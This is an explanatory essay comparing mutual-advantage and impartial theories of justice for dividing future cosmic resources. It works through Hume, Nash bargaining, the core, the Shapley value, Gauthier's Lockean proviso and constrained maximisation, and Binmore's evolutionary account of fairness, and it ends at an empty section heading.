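# Justice as mutual advantage or as impartiality in dividing the long-term future

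## What the dispute is about and how a bargain divides a resource

Justice as mutual advantage and justice as impartiality are two families of theory about what makes a division of benefits and burdens fair. On the mutual-advantage view, just terms are those that leave each rational party better off than no agreement would. On the impartial view, just terms must be acceptable from a standpoint that gives no weight to bargaining power. The two views often recommend much the same terms between people of roughly equal strength, but they disagree when some of those affected are far weaker than the rest.

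Suppose that the parties holding power at some later date agree on how to divide the resources of the long-term future. Would the shares be just because the parties agreed to them, or only if they also met a standard that doesn't depend on what each party could have taken or withheld?

### Why some writers expect such a division

The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in its galaxy. A civilisation that could use even nearby space would therefore have far more energy and matter to divide than any society so far. Some writers think that advanced AI could make this possible much sooner, and could also change who holds power when these resources are divided.

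They expect a bargain rather than a common plan because they expect people to go on wanting different things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the premise that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value humanity could achieve. Humanity could reach that range if nearly everyone with power arrived at the correct moral view and acted on it, but Forethought doubts this will happen. People now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy largely because these serve almost any goal, and that agreement would weaken as technology let people pursue exactly what they consider good. Someone who wants to maximise pleasure and someone who wants to maximise satisfied preferences would both start by curing disease, but the lives they went on to create could have little in common.

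If that is right, a very good future is most likely to come from partial agreement plus trade or compromise, and Forethought says so, provided conditions are favourable. One unfavourable condition is an early lock-in, an event after which later generations can no longer bring about a mostly great future, whatever they come to believe. An early settlement on terms that suited whoever was then strong might be such an event. A trade may also satisfy everyone who takes part in it and still be bad for beings who cannot press their own case. The essay lists chickens, people who do not yet exist, and digital minds (minds that run on computers) whose makers have designed them never to complain.

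### Hume's circumstances of justice

Agreements about shares serve a purpose only under certain conditions. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic account of those conditions in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He claimed that public usefulness is the sole origin of justice. He imagined changing the human condition in one respect at a time and asked whether rules of property would still be useful.

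David Hume argued that justice is useful only where goods are scarce but labour can increase them, and where people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantage of fair dealing. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) revived the social contract in modern philosophy, called these conditions the circumstances of justice. In Hume's view, if everyone had more than they could want, nobody would bother to claim property. People already leave air and water in common, and they treat land the same way in large, fertile countries with few inhabitants. If people were as fond of each neighbour as of themselves, they would not need promises or boundary stones, which married people already partly do without. Extreme want also makes justice useless. After a shipwreck people seize whatever will keep them alive, and a virtuous man who falls among ruffians arms himself with any sword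 he can reach, whoever owns it.

Whether space would bring the abundance that Hume thought would make justice unnecessary depends on what people want. Someone who wants a comfortable life would soon have all he could use, but someone who thinks that more happy lives are always better would have a use for every star. Two people of the second kind with different ideas of happiness would still face scarcity, however much they had to divide.

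Hume's further condition, rough equality of power, is the one that causes the trouble. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought our humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards them. They would keep their possessions only by our permission. In modern terms, such creatures are powerless parties. They have interests but no leverage, which is the power to help or harm others enough to change what those others will concede.

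Hume did not think that everything outside justice is permitted. He placed animals plainly outside justice, but still thought compassion a real check on how we treat them. He also recognized that people can be mistaken about who is powerless. Europeans' superiority over the peoples of the Americas, he wrote, tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same relation to those peoples as to animals, and they abandoned humanity as well as justice. Women in many countries had no property, yet they were commonly able to break up the men's "confederacy" by means other than force. But Hume offered no claim of right for a being that really has no leverage, so its treatment depends on the kindness of the strong.

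### Two traditions and two kinds of contract

The political philosopher Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), contrasted the two families under the names used here and examined both Hume and Rawls in light of that contrast. Nielsen (1994), in *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality*, traces the impartial tradition to Immanuel Kant and the mutual-advantage tradition to Thomas Hobbes. He reports that Barry and Will Kymlicka thought Rawls had combined the two incoherently. The difficulty is that if people keep to just terms because doing so benefits them, the terms have to track bargaining power, since anyone whose share fell short of his power would have a motive to upset the arrangement. So if the terms must not track bargaining power, people need some other motive for keeping to them, such as the belief that what happens to others matters in itself.

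Nielsen himself denied that these are rival accounts of one thing. He argued that justice is the equal consideration of everyone's legitimate interests, and that Hobbes's followers offer prudent advice on why it is usually in people's interest to behave as just people do. On that reading, the answer to the opening question is that agreement alone never makes shares just. But a defender of mutual advantage can concede the word "justice" to Nielsen and still ask why a strong party should accept less than it could get, and calling this a question about prudence does not answer it.

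Both traditions have used the idea of a social contract, and philosophers now distinguish contractarianism from contractualism. Contractarianism grounds morality in agreement for mutual advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes the parties as mainly self-interested people who accept moral rules because they are vulnerable to one another and can all gain by cooperating. Contractualism grounds morality in what people could justify to one another as equals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, contractualists want to justify themselves to others as an end in itself, whereas contractarians want to do so only as a strategy for getting others to serve the contractarians' interests.

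The labels concern where morality gets its authority and do not settle how equal the results will be. Hobbes argued from self-interest to an absolute sovereign because he thought life without one would be so bad that almost any terms were an improvement. Rippon, Zala and colleagues note in *Thinking about justice* that later contractarians such as David Gauthier have argued from self-interest to democratic and egalitarian institutions. Much of the difference comes from how they describe the situation without an agreement, which has an exact role in bargaining theory.

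### The Nash bargaining solution

Bargaining theory begins with the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The cooperative surplus is what agreement produces beyond the total the parties would have without it. A theory of bargaining must then specify how rational parties would divide the surplus.

The mathematician John Nash gave the best-known answer. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two highly rational people, equal in bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences. Each has a utility function, a scale of numbers that records how strongly he prefers one outcome to another, gambles included. Write u_A and u_B for the utilities that A and B get from a deal, and d_A and d_B for their utilities at the disagreement point. Among the deals that leave neither party worse off than no deal, the Nash solution is the one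 that makes this product as large as possible:

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

Nash showed that maximizing the product of the two parties' gains is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, each of which looks modest on its own. First, the parties never settle on a deal when another available deal would be better for both. Second, if the situation looks the same from either side, they gain equally. Third, the units of the utility scales make no difference, since doubling all the numbers that describe A's preferences does not change what A prefers. Fourth, if the parties would settle on some deal out of a wide range, they would still settle on it if some of the deals they had passed over were no longer available. Economists call this last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives.

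The proof starts with the deal that has the largest product of gains and rescales the two utilities so that this deal gives each party a gain of exactly 1. No available deal can then give a total gain of more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and the original deal otherwise would have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of the original deal. So every available deal lies inside a larger, symmetrical region whose outer edge is the line where gains add up to 2. In that region, the no-waste and equal-treatment conditions select a gain of 1 each. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, this is also the solution for the smaller set of deals the parties actually face.

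Suppose A and B can divide 100 units of a resource that both value linearly, so that each further unit is worth as much to them as the last. Without an agreement, A keeps 40 units, B keeps 10, and the remaining 50, the cooperative surplus, go to waste, perhaps in a conflict. The Nash solution gives A 65 and B 35, so each gains 25, and the product of these gains is 625. An even split of 50 and 50 would give A a gain of 10 and B a gain of 40, for a product of 400. Nash concluded more generally that parties who value money linearly each make the same money profit. Because the gains are equal, the final shares differ by as much as the fallbacks did, which here is 30 units.

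The shares therefore depend on the disagreement point. Suppose A could threaten to leave B with nothing if talks failed, though carrying out the threat would use up 2 of A's own units. The fallbacks would become 38 and 0, the surplus 62, and the Nash solution would give A 69 and B 31. A would gain 4 units without carrying out the threat. Rawls had this in mind when he objected to the principle "to each according to his threat advantage". Nash's 1950 paper set such cases aside by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Gauthier tries to exclude them by limiting what may count as a starting point.

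The result also depends on the assumption that utility is linear. If B's gain in utility instead grows with the square root of its gain in units, each extra unit is worth less to B than the one before, and the Nash solution gives A about 73.3 units and B about 26.7. B gets less because it is easier to satisfy. In a division of the far future, this would favour parties who have a use for unlimited resources over those who mainly want a secure and modest share.

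### What the formula does and does not establish

Critics have mostly attacked the independence condition. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives*, describes it as long criticized in the field, and Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. Their rule gives each party a gain in proportion to the largest gain that party could have hoped for. Suppose B has no use for more than 40 units. The Nash solution stays the same, because B was only going to get 35. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, however, the shares become 71.25 for A and 28.75 for B, because A's largest possible gain is still 50 units while B's has fallen to 30. Rationality does not obviously settle whether B's smaller possible gain should count against B. In the original example, each party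 could gain at most 50 units and both rules give shares of 65 and 35, so the choice between them does not affect the numbers used from here on.

Another doubt is whether the split of 65 and 35 is a prediction of what rational bargainers would accept or a judgment about what each is due. Nash spoke of "fair bargains", but he justified equal treatment by the parties' equal bargaining skill, which is a fact about them and not a moral claim on their behalf. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1950), another paper from the same year, describes two ways to reach a solution, either from axioms or by modelling the negotiation as a game in which each side chooses its moves separately. The negotiation model supports the prediction. The moral judgment requires the further premise that each party is due what rational bargainers would accept, and the two traditions dispute this premise.

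### Adding a party with no leverage

Suppose the example also includes a third party, C, who has interests and would value a share of the 100 units as much as anyone. But C owns nothing and can neither help nor harm A or B.

With three parties, we have to consider what each possible group, or coalition, could secure by itself. A alone can secure 40 units, B 10, and C none. A and B together can secure all 100. Adding C to any group doesn't change its total, so A and C together can still secure 40, and B and C can still secure 10.

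One of the two main tools economists use for such cases is the core, the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. Suppose someone proposes to give C 5 units. A and B can leave together, secure the full 100 and share the extra 5, so the proposal fails. Any proposal that gives C a positive amount fails for the same reason. The core therefore contains every division in which A gets between 40 and 90, B gets the rest, and C gets 0.

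The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, picks a single division by giving each party a share based on what it contributes. The division cannot simply give each party what the whole group would lose if it left, because that would be 90 for A and 60 for B, or 150 units out of a stock of 100. Shapley's method instead takes the amount each party adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over all the orders in which they could join. A adds 40 when it joins before B and 90 when it joins after, for an average of 65. B adds 10 when it joins before A and 60 when it joins after, for an average of 35. C adds nothing in any order. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the standard name "dummy player" for a participant who contributes 0 to every coalition. The Shapley value of such a player is 0.

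Suppose instead that a division is valid only if C also agrees, and that if C refuses, everyone returns to the disagreement point of 40, 10 and 0. The three-party Nash solution maximises the product of the three gains, and with linear values it splits the surplus of 50 into three equal parts of about 16.7.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Nash solution, only A and B must consent | 65 | 35 | 0 |
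| Core, only A and B must consent | 40 to 90 | 10 to 60 | 0 |
| Shapley value, only A and B must consent | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Nash solution, C must consent too | 56.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| Shapley value, C must consent too | 56.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

(The last two rows add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.)

C is no stronger, richer or more useful than before, and the formula is the same. The Shapley value changes along with the Nash result, because A and B can no longer secure the surplus without C. C had been shut out by the list of parties whose consent counts, and Nash's axioms don't fix that list. This bears on what many philosophers call the vulnerability objection, or the exclusion objection, which says that under bargaining theories of justice powerless parties are owed nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names severely disabled people, the global poor and animals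 among those whom contractarian theories threaten to leave out. The objection is sound against a theory that counts only those who can contribute or do damage, but not against the Nash formula itself, which treats C as well as anyone else once C is a party.

Power still affects the division even when C's consent is required. An equal division, which is one simple impartial standard, would give each party 33.3 units. C with a veto gets half of that, because A and B still start from fallbacks that C lacks. Admitting C also leaves A and B with about 8.3 fewer units each, and since C can neither help nor harm them, neither has a self-interested reason to accept the loss. An impartial theory can require C's consent from the outset, but under a mutual-advantage theory A and B need a motive for requiring it.

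## Gauthier's theory of fair shares as rational agreement

Thomas Hobbes thought that self-interest gives people a motive to accept limits on what they take, so long as they can harm one another. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that people without a government would live in a war of each against all, in which nobody could count on keeping what he grew or built. Even the weakest could kill the strongest, so nobody would be safe. Weikard (1997) points out in *Contractarian Approaches to Intergenerational Justice* that this rough equality gives everyone at least some bargaining power, which C lacks. In Hobbes's account, each person has a reason to give up the liberty to take whatever he can, if the others do too. But Hobbes also imagined a "Foole" who asks why he should keep his side of a bargain after the other party has performed, when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes answered that people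 who break their word cannot expect others to accept them as allies, and he wanted a sovereign with the power to punish them.

David Gauthier tried to answer Hobbes's Foole without relying on a sovereign to enforce agreements. His *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends morality as a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of individual interest. Gauthier first limits what people may bring into a bargain, then gives a rule for splitting the surplus, and finally argues that rational people will keep the agreement.

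### What Gauthier assumes about people

Gauthier starts from people who choose whatever best serves their aims, and he does not assume they have any moral beliefs. Margaret Moore explains that this is attractive because nobody doubts that self-interest can move people to act, so if moral rules further our interests, it is easy to see why we would follow them.

The bargainers' aims need not be selfish. Gauthier distinguishes interests in the self, such as a wish for one's own comfort, from interests of the self, which are whatever a person wants, for himself or for anything else. Rational choice depends on interests of the self, so someone who wants to preserve forests can bargain for that. But Gauthier assumes that the parties don't care about one another's interests while they bargain, partly so that nobody can exploit another's affection.

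His defenders can also argue that the theory stops anyone from living at another's expense. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, says that agreement represents each person's right to refuse terms under which he would lose something and gain nothing. Classical utilitarianism lacks this protection, because a large enough gain to others can outweigh one person's loss. A defender of Gauthier could make the same complaint about an equal division among A, B and C, since C would receive 33.3 units and contribute nothing.

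People with these aims don't always need morality. In a perfectly competitive market, buyers and sellers take prices as given, and when each does what is best for himself, nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, called choice against a fixed background "parametric". Choice is "strategic" when each person's best move depends on what others will do, and theirs on what he will do. In his example, Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, while Brian wants to go only if Jane does. Gauthier argued that pure maximising fails in strategic cases, and that moral principles are the ones rational people would use instead. He thought Rawls had missed this, because the people in Rawls's theory cannot tell themselves apart from anyone else and so have nothing to bargain about.

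### The Lockean proviso

A fair bargaining procedure cannot make up for an unfair starting point, so Gauthier had to say which holdings people may bring to the bargain. He adapted a condition from John Locke, who held that people may take unowned goods as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Weikard explains why this condition is too strict for scarce goods. If there are more people than apples, whoever takes the last apple leaves too little for the rest. Whoever takes the one before it therefore leaves nothing that others may rightfully take, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier apple, so nobody may take even the first. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick avoided this result by reading Locke as requiring only that an acquisition make nobody worse off.

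Gauthier's version of the Lockean proviso forbids bettering one's own situation through an interaction that worsens someone else's. A worsens B's situation if B ends up worse off than B could expect to be in A's absence. For example, A worsens B's situation by draining B's well. If A merely refuses to share its own well, it fails to improve B's situation, which the proviso allows.

*Right constraints* (Lehning, 1990) sets out the rights that Gauthier derives from this comparison. Each person has a right to his own body and abilities, because he could use them if nobody else were there. Someone who damages the fruits of another's labour owes him full compensation, which leaves him with no net loss but need not match the market price. People may also hold exclusive rights to land and goods where this benefits everyone, for example by giving owners the security to specialise and trade.

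Suppose A took 15 of its 40 units from B by force, and each party would have 25 without A's interference. The proviso then moves the starting point to 25 each. The table compares this starting point with the earlier ones, with the surplus split equally in each case.

| Starting point | A starts with | B starts with | A's final share | B's final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's threat to leave B with nothing | 38 | 0 | 69 | 31 |
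| Current holdings | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Holdings under the proviso, if A took 15 by force | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

If A had produced all 40 units itself without harming B, the proviso would leave the starting point at 40 and 10. The proviso removes only the advantages of coercion, not those of talent. Gauthier called the result impartial, but it still gives weight to one kind of bargaining power, the ability to produce more than others and withhold what one produces.

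Lehning objects that Gauthier assumes these rights and that nobody bargains over them, although the theory claims to derive morality from agreement. Gauthier accepted the description and said that rights are the starting point for agreement, not its outcome. He defended the comparison with the other person's absence as "in no way arbitrary", since each person can use his own powers alone but can use another's only if the other is there. He also argued that someone who chose principles without knowing her own identity would choose the proviso. Lehning replies that the chooser's ignorance does not remove the effects of unequal talent, because the comparison she uses preserves them. Rawls rejected the comparison because he saw no sense in working out what each person would have had outside society and adjusting shares to match.

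Lehning proposes that the parties agree on their rights before they bargain over the surplus. But that agreement would need its own starting point. If the parties bargained over rights with the power they actually have, A's seizure would again count in A's favour. If they started from some fairer position, that position would need a justification that does not appeal to a bargain. So the proviso does look like a moral premise unless Gauthier can show that even the strong have a reason to accept it.

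### Minimax relative concession

After fixing the starting point, Gauthier has each party make a maximum claim, which is the most it could receive while leaving the other parties no worse off than they started. With starting points of 40 and 10, A's maximum claim is 90 and B's is 60. These add up to 150, but there are only 100 units, so at least one party must give something up. Gauthier measures what each gives up as a fraction of the most it could have gained:

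relative concession = (maximum claim − share received) / (maximum claim − starting point)

A party's relative concession ranges from 0, if it gets its whole claim, to 1, if it gets only its starting point. The rule of minimax relative concession selects the division in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. If A and B each received 50 units, A's concession would be (90 − 50)/50, or 0.8, and B's would be (60 − 50)/50, or 0.2. If A received 65 and B received 35, both concessions would be 0.5. Moving a unit from either party to the other would raise the losing party's concession above 0.5, so the rule selects this division.

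Gauthier's argument for the rule depends on the parties being equally rational. Someone has to concede, or everyone stays at the starting point. But no rational person will make a larger relative concession than he would expect another rational person to make in his place, so the parties settle where the largest relative concession is as small as possible. Because concessions are measured as fractions, the units of each party's utility scale cancel out, and nobody has to compare A's satisfaction with B's.

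C fares as badly here as under the core and the Shapley value. Gauthier limits each party's claim to gains that require its participation, since the others would rather exclude a party than give it a share of what they can produce alone. C's maximum claim is therefore 0, the same as its starting point, so C has nothing to concede, which is how the exclusion objection arises for Gauthier. If C's consent were necessary, C could claim the whole surplus of 50, and equal concessions of two-thirds each would give the same 56.7, 26.7 and 16.7 as the Nash solution.

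For two parties, minimax relative concession gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. In the earlier case where B has no use for more than 40 units, B's maximum claim falls to 40 and each party's concession is 0.375. B then gets less than under the Nash solution, which also describes fully rational bargainers. Gauthier therefore needs a reason to measure concessions against maximum claims. Equal rationality does not supply one, because it requires the parties to treat like concessions alike but leaves open how to measure them.

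*The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers*, a critique that Cambridge put online in 2010, restates the rule of minimising equal relative concessions as one of maximising equal relative advantages, though this equivalence requires more assumptions than Gauthier first thought. The critique also considers whether the social inequalities built into the maximum claims are acceptable. For example, if bargainer A claims 90 units and B claims 60 only because A started with 30 more, equal concessions leave the same 30-unit gap in their final shares.

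### Constrained maximisation

Suppose A and B have agreed on 65 and 35 units, and each must carry out its part without knowing whether the other will. If one side breaks the agreement while the other keeps it, the cheat gains 10, the honest party loses 30, and 20 are wasted. If both break it, they return to 40 and 10.

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | A 65, B 35 | A 35, B 45 |
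| A breaks it | A 75, B 5 | A 40, B 10 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both are honest. A gets 75 instead of 65 by cheating an honest B, and 40 instead of 35 by cheating a dishonest one. If the two dealt with each other repeatedly, fear of losing future business might keep them honest. Gauthier wanted an argument that would also cover people who deal with each other only once.

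Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever he would gain by it. A constrained maximiser keeps an agreement if she expects the others to keep it, its terms are fair or nearly fair, and it leaves her better off than if everyone cheated. She still cheats people she knows to be cheats, so they can't easily exploit her. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another and get 65 in A's position. A straightforward maximiser in the same position would get only 40, because nobody would cooperate with him. A rational person choosing between the dispositions would therefore choose to be a constrained maximiser.

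People cannot read one another perfectly, but Gauthier thought they do better than guess. He called them translucent. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a cheat for an honest partner and suffers for it. With the payoffs above, the expected results for someone in A's position are:

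constrained maximiser: 40 + 25rp − 5(1 − r)q

straightforward maximiser: 40 + 35rq

Suppose half the population practises constraint, honest people recognise each other with probability p = 0.8, and cheats fool them with probability q = 0.3. Constraint then yields 49.25 units and cheating yields 45.25. If cheats become harder to spot and q rises to 0.6, constraint yields 48.5 and cheating 50.5. In general, constraint yields more than cheating only if p/q is greater than 1.4 + 0.2(1 − r)/r, where r is the share of people who practise constraint. Honest people must therefore recognise each other more than 1.6 times as often as cheats fool them when half the population practises constraint, and more than 3.2 times as often when only a tenth does. Gauthier's conclusion thus depends on how well people can tell who is honest, which a theory of rationality cannot guarantee, and a skilled liar in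 a trusting society is a counterexample to it.

A more philosophical difficulty arises after B has performed. A can have 75 units by cheating or 65 by keeping its word. Gauthier said that if it was rational for A to adopt the disposition, it is rational for A to act on it. Many critics deny this. A person can benefit from becoming someone who will do something foolish, for instance if a rich eccentric offers a reward for it, and the act can still be foolish when the time comes. Gauthier's argument gives A a good reason to want to be trustworthy, and if A has really become trustworthy, it will keep its word. The argument is weaker if A can reconsider its disposition once B has performed.

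### Why the strong would bargain from the proviso

Gauthier's theory requires the strong to accept the proviso out of self-interest, and he argued that agreements based on coercion don't last. In his example, masters free their slaves in return for a promise of continued service. Both sides seem to gain, since the masters no longer pay for guards and the slaves no longer suffer violence. But once the masters have given up their power to coerce, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving.

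The story works because the masters give up that power. In the earlier example, A took 15 units from B by force. Bargaining from current holdings would then give A 65 units, while bargaining under the proviso would give it 50. If A can still seize what B has, B has a reason to keep to the worse terms. If A had to use 10 units on enforcement, it would still end up with 55, more than it would get under the proviso. A would be better off under the proviso only if enforcement took more than 15 units.

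Gauthier also relied on the weaker party's willingness to refuse. He thought rational people are narrowly compliant, meaning they keep only agreements that are fair or nearly fair by his standards. If B will reject anything less than 50, A does better to offer 50 than to stay at 40. In *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, Koons (1994) credits Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman with finding a problem in this disposition and proposes a new definition to solve it. Even on a sound definition, however, A could refuse anything less than 65, and B would then do better to accept 35 than to stay at 10. Refusal is as useful to A as to B, and Gauthier can call B's refusal rational but not A's only if he has already shown that the proviso sets the right starting point.

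Weikard reports a different reason for restraint, from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. Powerful people may later become weak, so they might give the weak some rights as insurance. But this works only if nobody can reopen the agreement when power changes hands, and a party that is sure of staying strong has no such reason for restraint. The strong would also protect the weak only to the extent that they feared becoming weak themselves, which might be much less than the proviso requires.

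### Gauthier's later revisions

Gauthier later changed his account of when it is rational to act on an earlier intention. According to MacIntosh's (2022) summary of Gauthier's 1994 article "Assure and Threaten", a rational person does not carry out an intention when she expects to end up worse off than if she had never formed it. This condition allows A to keep its promise to B, which leaves A with 65 units rather than the 40 it would have had without an agreement. But if A threatens to leave B with nothing and B refuses to give in, a rational A would not carry out the threat, because doing so would leave it with 38 units, and it would have had 40 if it had never made the threat. B knows this, so it has no reason to give in.

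The revision gives Gauthier a reason to exclude the threat point of 38 and 0 without appealing to morality. It does much less to justify the rest of the proviso, because A may already have the 15 units it took from B and would lose nothing by keeping them. The revision also does not exclude a threat that A would profit from carrying out.

By 2013, in "Twenty-Five On", Gauthier had given up the idea that rational choice is a kind of maximising. He now held that rational people follow a shared plan that divides the gains fairly and leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A division passes his test of fairness, maximin proportionate gain, if it makes the smallest proportion of potential gain that anyone receives as large as possible. For A and B, the fair division is still 65 and 35. He also addressed the objection that the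 bargain he imagined never took place. Following the terms people would have agreed to, he said, brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That may persuade someone who already values voluntary association, but A may not value it.

Paul Hurley, reviewing Gauthier's *Rational Deliberation* (2022), considers these later essays the more significant part of Gauthier's work. Benefit is only one source of reasons in them. Gauthier thought that a person who keeps promises purely for gain is not truly moral, just as a person who keeps company with someone purely for gain is not a true friend. Both practices benefit the people in them, but only if those people take friendship or a promise as a reason in itself. Gauthier used the later theory to criticise existing societies. He wrote that an elite group of males has organised most of them to take the lion's share of the benefits.

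These changes make the theory more like ordinary morality, but they weaken the claim that it can persuade someone with no moral beliefs. If A asks why it should keep its word for 65 units when it could have 75, Gauthier's later answer is that A and B both do better if both reason as cooperators, since they get 65 and 35 instead of 40 and 10. But once B has done its part, A is choosing between 65 and 75. If A cares only about its own aims, it can agree that cooperative reasoning is better for both of them and still take the 75.

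## Binmore's account of fairness as a product of bargaining

Ken Binmore, an economist and game theorist, agrees that A would take the 75 units if the two parties were never going to meet again, and he doesn't think A would be making a mistake. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) doubts that people have any inner mechanism that binds them to honest play, because nearly all laboratory subjects end up cheating after about ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma for money. He wants to explain why people have norms of fairness at all, and he appeals only to what serves their own aims in repeated dealings with one another. He does not try to give an amoral person a reason to be fair in a single encounter.

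### The game of life and the folk theorem

Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, calls these repeated dealings the game of life. Its rules are the facts that nobody can choose to change, such as the laws of physics and the current state of technology. A state's laws are not rules of the game, because people can break them, and the police and judges who enforce them are players with their own interests. For Binmore, a social contract is a set of shared understandings about how to play. It lasts only if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's way of acting is a best reply to what the others do.

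Suppose A and B face the same division of 100 units every year and have agreed that A gets 65 and B gets 35. In any year when they fail to cooperate, they get only 40 and 10. If A cheats, it gains 10 units once, but B refuses to cooperate from then on and A loses 25 units in every later year. A therefore does better to keep the agreement as long as it values a unit next year at more than about 29% of a unit now, and the same is true of B.

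The same reasoning applies to shares other than 65 and 35. Several game theorists independently discovered the general result, now known as the folk theorem, in the early 1950s. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on him when he responds as well as he can. According to the folk theorem, patient players who can observe one another's conduct can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least his minimax payoff. For A and B those payoffs are 40 and 10, so A's share could settle anywhere between 40 and 90. The punishments that sustain such arrangements are usually mild. Binmore mentions a gruffer greeting or a shoulder turned slightly away, though diamond traders in Antwerp exclude anyone they suspect of cheating.

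The folk theorem explains how self-interested people can cooperate without a sovereign, but it allows far too many ways of doing so. A leader could pick one, but Binmore thinks that our foraging ancestors had no leaders and that fairness evolved to do this job instead. He compares fairness to the rules for driving on the right in France and on the left in Japan, where any rule is better than none. The comparison is only partly apt, because A cares a great deal whether it gets 50 units or 80, while people don't much mind which side of the road they drive on.

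### From sharing food to the veil of ignorance

Vampire bats die if they go a few nights without blood, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate some for a hungry roostmate that has helped it before. Binmore thinks fairness originated in this kind of mutual insurance. Two foragers who agree in advance to share what they find don't know which of them will come home with food, so each has a reason to care how much the unlucky one gets. He suggests that people later applied the same reasoning to situations without real uncertainty by pretending that they might turn out to be somebody else.

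That pretence is the veil of ignorance, which Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both used to argue about how society ought to be organised. Binmore treats it as a simplified description of something people already do when they share a dish or take turns to speak. In what he calls the game of morals, anyone may at any time ask to bargain behind the veil over how to play the game of life. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, stresses that people rarely carry out such a bargain and instead go straight to the result they would expect from it.

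To bargain in this way, people must be able to compare one person's situation with another's. They do this through empathetic preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Someone who would rather be Eve wearing a fig leaf than Adam eating an apple has an empathetic preference, and he must judge each position by the tastes of the person in it, not by his own. This differs from sympathy because he can prefer Eve's position without wanting Eve to do well.

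Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, a person's empathetic preferences amount to a rate at which he trades one party's units of utility against the other's. Binmore expresses this rate by giving each party a positive number called a social index, and only the ratio between the indices matters. Within a family, he thinks the indices follow genetic relatedness, so that a full cousin's welfare counts for an eighth of one's own. People then came to treat outsiders as honorary relatives, and culture decided how close a relative each outsider was.

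Binmore cites as evidence the hunter-gatherers who survived into the twentieth century, from the Kalahari to Greenland, who tolerated no bosses and shared food very equally. He also cites laboratory experiments in which social psychologists found that people divide gains in proportion to how worthy they think each person is. Neither finding shows that people reason from behind a veil of ignorance. Ślepowroński adds that nearly all of these foragers eat food within days of finding it, and that most now live where farming is hard, so they may be poor models of our ancestors.

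### Why enforcement changes the fair division

With linear values, as in the earlier examples, every division of the 100 units has the same total value. The rules are easier to compare if one party's values are curved. Suppose A values a units at a, B values the remaining units at 10√(100 − a), and both get 0 without agreement. Suppose also that the social indices are equal, so one unit of A's utility counts as much as one of B's.

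| Rule | Units to A | Units to B | Value to A | Value to B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 61.8 | 38.2 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 123.6 |
| Nash solution | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 57.7 | 124.4 |
| Largest sum | 75 | 25 | 75 | 50 | 125 |

The equal-gains division solves a = 10√(100 − a). The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two values, which happens when A has twice as many units as B. The sum of the values is largest when B has 25 units, because moving one more unit would then add as much to one party as it took from the other.

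Behind the veil, A and B each suppose they have an even chance of turning out to be either party. A division of 75 and 25 is worth 75 to whoever is A and 50 to whoever is B, an average of 62.5. No other division has a higher average, so both will choose this one if an outside power, such as a benign leader or strong pressure from peers, will enforce whatever they agree. Binmore concludes that external enforcement leads to utilitarian norms, as Harsanyi had argued.

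Without an enforcer, nothing binds whoever turns out to be B to the first result. B has 50 but could expect 62.5 from a fresh start behind the veil, so B has reason to demand a re-run. The economist Robert Sugden, in his comment on Binmore's lecture, describes the right to make this demand as the point where Binmore departs from his predecessors. B stops having a reason to use it only when both positions are equally good, which here means 61.8 each. The parties get slightly less on average, 61.8 instead of 62.5, but their agreement needs no enforcer. Harsanyi and Rawls had both assumed that people would feel committed to the original deal, which Binmore calls wishful thinking.

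When the indices differ, equal gains become proportional gains. Write x for what a party gets, s for what it has without agreement and w for its social index. The egalitarian solution is the best available division at which

(x_A − s_A) / w_A = (x_B − s_B) / w_B

while the utilitarian solution makes x_A/w_A + x_B/w_B as large as possible. A large index helps a party under the first rule, because it entitles that party to a larger gain. It hurts the same party under the second, because dividing by a large number makes its gains count for less.

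### How the indices come to follow power

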